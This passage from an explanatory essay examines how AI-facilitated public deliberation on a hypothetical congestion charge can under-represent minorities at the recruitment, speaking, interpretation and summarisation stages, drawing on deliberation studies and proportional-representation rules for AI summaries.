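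The Camden trial shows what human facilitators can add to a discussion, though it didn't test facilitators who use AI drafts. The 41 residents spent part of their three online sessions with trained facilitators. For the rest, they largely ran the discussion themselves, and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice, and between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas in these self-run discussions.

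One participant noticed that two others still "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous. Several participants thought the discussions were too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Demos reports that conversations rarely dry up that quickly with trained facilitators, and concludes that the "jury's still out" on doing without them.

Silence is a serious problem for an AI trying to learn values because it can easily look like agreement. A human facilitator might invite Gwen to speak, or talk to her privately during a break. An AI could ask for her view in a private message, without suggesting an answer. If she doesn't reply, the AI should record that it doesn't know what she thinks.

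## Whose values are learned?

If Gwen says nothing, the AI can message her because she is in the session. It can't message the thousands of other people the congestion charge would affect. Their values can be lost at four points: the organisers may not invite anyone like them, those who come may not speak, the model may misinterpret what they say, and the final summary may leave it out.

### Who is invited?

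Suppose one in ten of the city's adults drives to work at night because no buses run then, and the council picks five residents at random. Each has a 90% chance of not being one of these night workers, so the chance that the group includes none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, anything the AI learned about night workers would come from people who work during the day.

Larger groups are less likely to miss them. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. That is enough to include someone from a 10% minority, but not always someone from a 1% minority:

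| Minority's share of the population | Chance that 5 people include none of them | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 13% |

Running many small groups only partly helps. With 100 random groups of five, about 50 of the 500 participants would be night workers. But about 59 of the groups would have no night workers, so most participants would never discuss the charge with one.

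The council could reserve places for particular groups, which statisticians call stratified sampling. But it can do this only for groups it has thought of. A sample could match the city on age, gender and region without including anyone who works at night.

Researchers often recruit from online panels, whose members have signed up to take part in studies. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the Habermas Machine's training sample was 2,110 people from a UK platform of this kind, though the 2024 paper counts 2,473. The researchers hadn't tried to match the UK population, but the sample was reasonably representative except for having too few people over 65. The machine worked equally well for a later sample that did match the population, so the shortage may have done little harm overall. But older people could have received worse statements without changing the average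 much, and the paper calls for tests on particular groups.

A council can also let anyone take part. This may bring in concerns that the organisers hadn't thought of, but the participants select themselves. Enríquez and colleagues argue that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. Governments that invite written comments on a proposed rule can receive huge numbers of submissions, many of them duplicates, from people who never engage with each other's views. An AI that treated each submission as independent evidence might mostly learn the values of whichever group organised the most submissions.

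A lottery prevents campaigners from filling the room, but people can still decline the invitation. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone) notes that those who accept may differ systematically from those who don't. For example, if 30% of residents have low wages, and 2% of them accept compared with 6% of everyone else, low earners will make up only 12.5% of the volunteers. The council could hold a second lottery among the volunteers and reserve 30% of the places for low earners. But a care worker who visits patients every evening would still be missing, and a low earner with free evenings would take her place.

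Help with wages and childcare might bring in someone who would otherwise stay away. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) starts from the expectation that money and free time affect people's willingness to take part more than anything else. A lottery with reserved places and good support is probably the best of these recruitment methods for estimating how common a view is, but open participation is better for finding views nobody expected.

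### Who is affected but absent?

A perfect sample of the city's residents would still leave out people who drive in from neighbouring towns. They would pay the charge but have no vote in the city. Habermas's ideal of full inclusion requires that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". No real session meets this standard, so someone has to decide whose absence matters most.

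Organisers can start with the people a decision affects instead of the general public. In the early 2000s, people in the United States worried that the rules for allocating kidney transplants were unfair to older patients and some demographic groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how public consultations encouraged everyone affected to contribute, and led to a new formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. A random sample of the public would have included hardly anyone on the waiting list.

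But that process took 20 years, and it isn't always obvious who counts as affected. If the council consulted only the drivers who would pay the charge, the AI would learn nothing from Ines about the air her children breathe.

The problem is larger when a discussion shapes a chatbot used around the world. The public constitution came from 1,002 US adults and the moral graph from 500 Americans. OpenAI's survey covered 19 countries but had only about 1,000 participants, an average of 53 per country. A 10% minority in one of those countries would have had about five participants, and most countries had none.

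A developer could create AI stand-ins for people missing from the deliberation, but checking the stand-ins would mean asking those people anyway. It would be simpler to ask the participants who else should be there. If Colin, a participant, mentions care workers from the next town, the organisers can invite one before they treat the record as complete.

### Who speaks?

Critics of deliberation have long argued that it favours people who are already privileged. In some experiments, women had less voice and authority in group discussions than men. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, and when groups with many women decided by majority. Siu's *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* also presents evidence that deliberation doesn't have to be unequal. The Tanzanian groups described earlier didn't follow their richer or male members either.

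An AI facilitator can prompt people who have gone quiet. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation with 414 people in groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had information that the others lacked. Some groups had a facilitator running on GPT-5 that sent messages to everyone, some had one that messaged each member privately, and some had none. The AI could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative.

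An AI facilitator can draw out more useful information without making people speak equally. The words were divided among members about as unequally with the AI as without it. But groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. Groups with the private facilitator averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without an AI could have been due to chance. Both kinds of facilitator also raised the share of groups that chose correctly from 33% to 57%.

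To learn people's values, it's more important to get each person's main reasons than to get the same number of words from everyone. We can't tell from the experiment whether nudging helped with this, because the AI used it alongside two other techniques. Speaking up was also much easier for the participants than telling your neighbours that you couldn't afford the charge. They earned a bonus for agreeing on the best candidate, and they had nothing to lose by revealing a stranger's qualifications.

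The Habermas Machine avoids some of this by having everyone write privately before it drafts anything. But some people write much more than others, so the machine may still learn much more about Colin than about Gwen.

### Whom does the model understand?

The model can misread a person even when they explain their view clearly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says that the risk mentioned earlier for people who write in non-standard English also applies to people who communicate most naturally in another language. The Habermas Machine's data came from the UK, so its results don't show how well it would work in a city where residents write in several languages.

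A model's average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a minority. Suppose a model predicts which of two statements a person prefers, and it is right 90% of the time for nine-tenths of residents but only 60% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87%, even though it does little better than chance for one resident in ten.

A model can also predict some opinions more accurately than others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models on the known opinions of Swiss candidates, German parties and US voters. Accuracy varied significantly across the political spectrum, and neutral positions remained hard to predict. A model with this weakness would struggle to predict the opinions of Gwen, whose vote might decide the result.

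In *Generative Social Choice*, a system for summarising public opinion, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn each person's answers into lists of points for use in a later step. They suggest this might reduce bias from people's writing styles. But if the model misunderstands an answer, the list will be wrong, so participants should check their own lists, preferably in their own language. Researchers could also write the same opinion in two dialects and see whether a model's predictions change.

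### Which views survive into the summary?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, mentioned earlier for its small model that predicts people's ratings, is the largest study of this question. It used 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, health insurance and refugees. Five AI models wrote 750 summaries of different sets of these opinions.

Each of the 4,500 judges rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers used the resulting dataset, DeliberationBank, to train a small model called DeliberationJudge, which then scored summaries by 18 AI models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were close together, from 0.550 for the weakest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Summaries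 improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

To study minorities, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and, separately, by using a computer to find opinions whose content was unusual for their side or theme. They also applied the computer method to all ten original questions.

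The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representation. After the researchers' conversion of the ratings, a gap of 0.125 equals one point on the judges' five-point scale.

| Opinions | Gap in score | Gap in points out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-described minority, AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual content, tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
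| Unusual content, AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unusual content, all ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Chosen at random, all ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap is consistent but fairly small. Across the ten questions, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 for the models, so switching models would not have helped much.

The two methods mostly picked out different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who thought they were in a minority wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs, as did many others. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but its author didn't feel part of a minority. An AI that looked only for unusual text would miss many people who feel that nobody shares their view.

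Part of the gap may also come from DeliberationJudge, which produced these scores in place of people and matches their judgements only moderately well. If it misses an unusual opinion in a summary, it will score that summary too low. Asking people who hold minority views to rate the summaries would show whether this happens. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to give rare views less space than common ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that a minority got less than its fair share.

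*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides weaker evidence that the order of opinions affects AI summaries than some descriptions of the study suggest. One version of the abstract lists sensitivity to order as a risk, and the full paper's introduction also mentions order bias. But tests of GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen model on 500 and 1,000 comments, reported in the appendix, found no consistent advantage for early or late comments. Shuffling the comments could still change a summary, even if no place in the order has an advantage on average.

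The 18 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026, and we can't assume that better models are fairer. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that larger models weren't consistently fairer when summarising political news. On one measure of balance, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion. But these models were also older, and summarising news differs from summarising a discussion.

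### When is a group owed a statement?

Fish and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether a minority got its fair share when an AI summarises many people's opinions in a short list of statements. If there are n people and k statements, a group of n/k people with similar enough views should get one of the statements. With 100 people and five statements, that is a group of 20.

Suppose 20 of 100 residents agree with Colin that the city should have a charge but exempt low earners. All 20 would give a statement saying so the top rating of 6. The AI instead writes five statements supporting a charge without an exemption, which these residents would rate no higher than 2. To check the list, we match each resident to one statement, with 20 residents per statement. The list breaks the rule if every possible matching leaves at least 20 people with statements they rate below some level, such as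 6, when they would all have rated another statement at that level. This list breaks the rule because Colin's group would rate any of the five statements at 2 or lower.

Fish and colleagues call this rule balanced justified representation. The matching keeps the list in proportion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that without the matching, two very popular opinions might satisfy the rule on a list of seven, and any opinions could fill the other five places. In a follow-up to Fish and colleagues' paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give an example with nine people on one side and one on the other. A summary with equally long statements for each side would be misleading. The balanced rule would give the nine people's view 90% of the space.

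Fish and colleagues also prove that a simple procedure satisfies the rule if the AI predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. The AI looks for the statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate as highly as possible, judging each statement by the lowest rating among those 20.
2. It adds the statement to the list and sets aside the 20 people who like it most.
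3. It repeats this with everyone else until it has five statements.

This follows because all 20 members of Colin's group are still there until the AI sets the first one aside, so until then it could write a statement that 20 people rate 6. It must therefore choose one at least as good, and the first member it sets aside gets a statement they rate 6.

This also shows how limited the guarantee is. The rule guarantees a good match for only one of the 20, and the other 19 could be matched poorly. A group of only 19 people has no guarantee. The city's night workers, who are 10% of the population, have none either unless the list has at least ten statements. If 20 people oppose the charge for reasons as different as Colin's and Ruth's, there may be no statement that suits them all.

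Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to test the procedure on the topic of abortion. They collected detailed opinions from 100 US residents and produced five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new group of 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 residents to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

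For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and just asked for five statements. On that list, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings, so the special procedure did only slightly better. It also came closer to satisfying the rule. The researchers looked for groups whose members could all have had a better match from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the special procedure and nine for the simple request, both well below 20. But this test compared each list with only five alternatives, and the rule covers every possible statement.

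In tests on the first 100 participants, the AI's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues developed a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as these errors grow.

### How merging in stages can erase a minority

Proportional rules can still fail when an AI summarises in stages, as in the plan from *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* for 1,000 residents at 100 tables of ten. Suppose each table includes one night worker who opposes the charge, making 100 in all, or 10% of the residents. If every table reports only its majority view, the next stage receives 100 statements in favour and no sign that anyone disagreed.

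The result depends on where people sit. If the 100 night workers had ten tables to themselves, ten of the 100 statements would express their view, which is exactly their share. With random seating, even a large minority shrinks:

| Minority's share of residents | Expected share of tables where it has a majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | almost zero |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 17% |

The paper doesn't propose reporting only majority views, and the Habermas Machine's statements give minorities some weight. But a proportional rule at each table wouldn't guarantee the night workers a statement either. With five statements for ten people, a group needs two members to be guaranteed one, and each table has only one night worker. If the rule were applied to a list of ten statements for the whole city, the night workers would be guaranteed one.

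Fish and colleagues prove a related limit on using small groups. If an AI never uses the views of more than (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people to write a statement, no procedure can guarantee a fair list. For n = 1,000 people and k = 5 statements, that is 160 people, far more than a table of ten. The proof uses contrived cases in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes, and these favourites crowd out the widely popular statements. With more realistic opinions, a random sample of the whole population can be enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

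The simplest remedy is for each table to report its disagreements with numbers and reasons, such as "nine in favour, one against because there are no buses at night". The next stage can then add up the 100 objections. Counting may also help within a single summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which a model works out how often opinions occur before it writes the summary. With larger models, this can improve coverage of minority opinions, but it is less reliable with smaller ones.

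### What can a small group tell us?

There is a good case for learning values from a small group, even an unrepresentative one. A survey asking 10,000 people only whether they supported the charge wouldn't reveal why night workers oppose it. One night worker in a group of five could explain why in a minute, and Tomas could ask whether she would accept a charge that ended at 8 p.m. If she said yes, the council would have found a problem with its plan and a possible solution.

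This shows that the reason exists and what might answer it, but not how many people share it or whether the council has found every important reason. The council needs 29 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who holds a reason shared by 10% of the population, and 299 if only 1% share it.

A well-chosen group can cover more reasons with fewer people. The council could invite a night worker, a shopkeeper, a disabled driver and a commuter from another town. But organisers can choose people this way only if they already suspect that those people's reasons differ. An open question to the whole city may reveal reasons nobody suspected, as long as the people who hold them reply.

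The council could therefore use small discussions to find and test reasons, then survey a representative sample to find out how common they are. The Camden trial partly reversed this order, putting an open question to many residents before the small-group discussions. If a survey found that a tenth of the city shared the night worker's objection, the AI could give it more weight. But that would not mean the other night workers had agreed to an 8 p.m. limit, because the one who came spoke only for herself.
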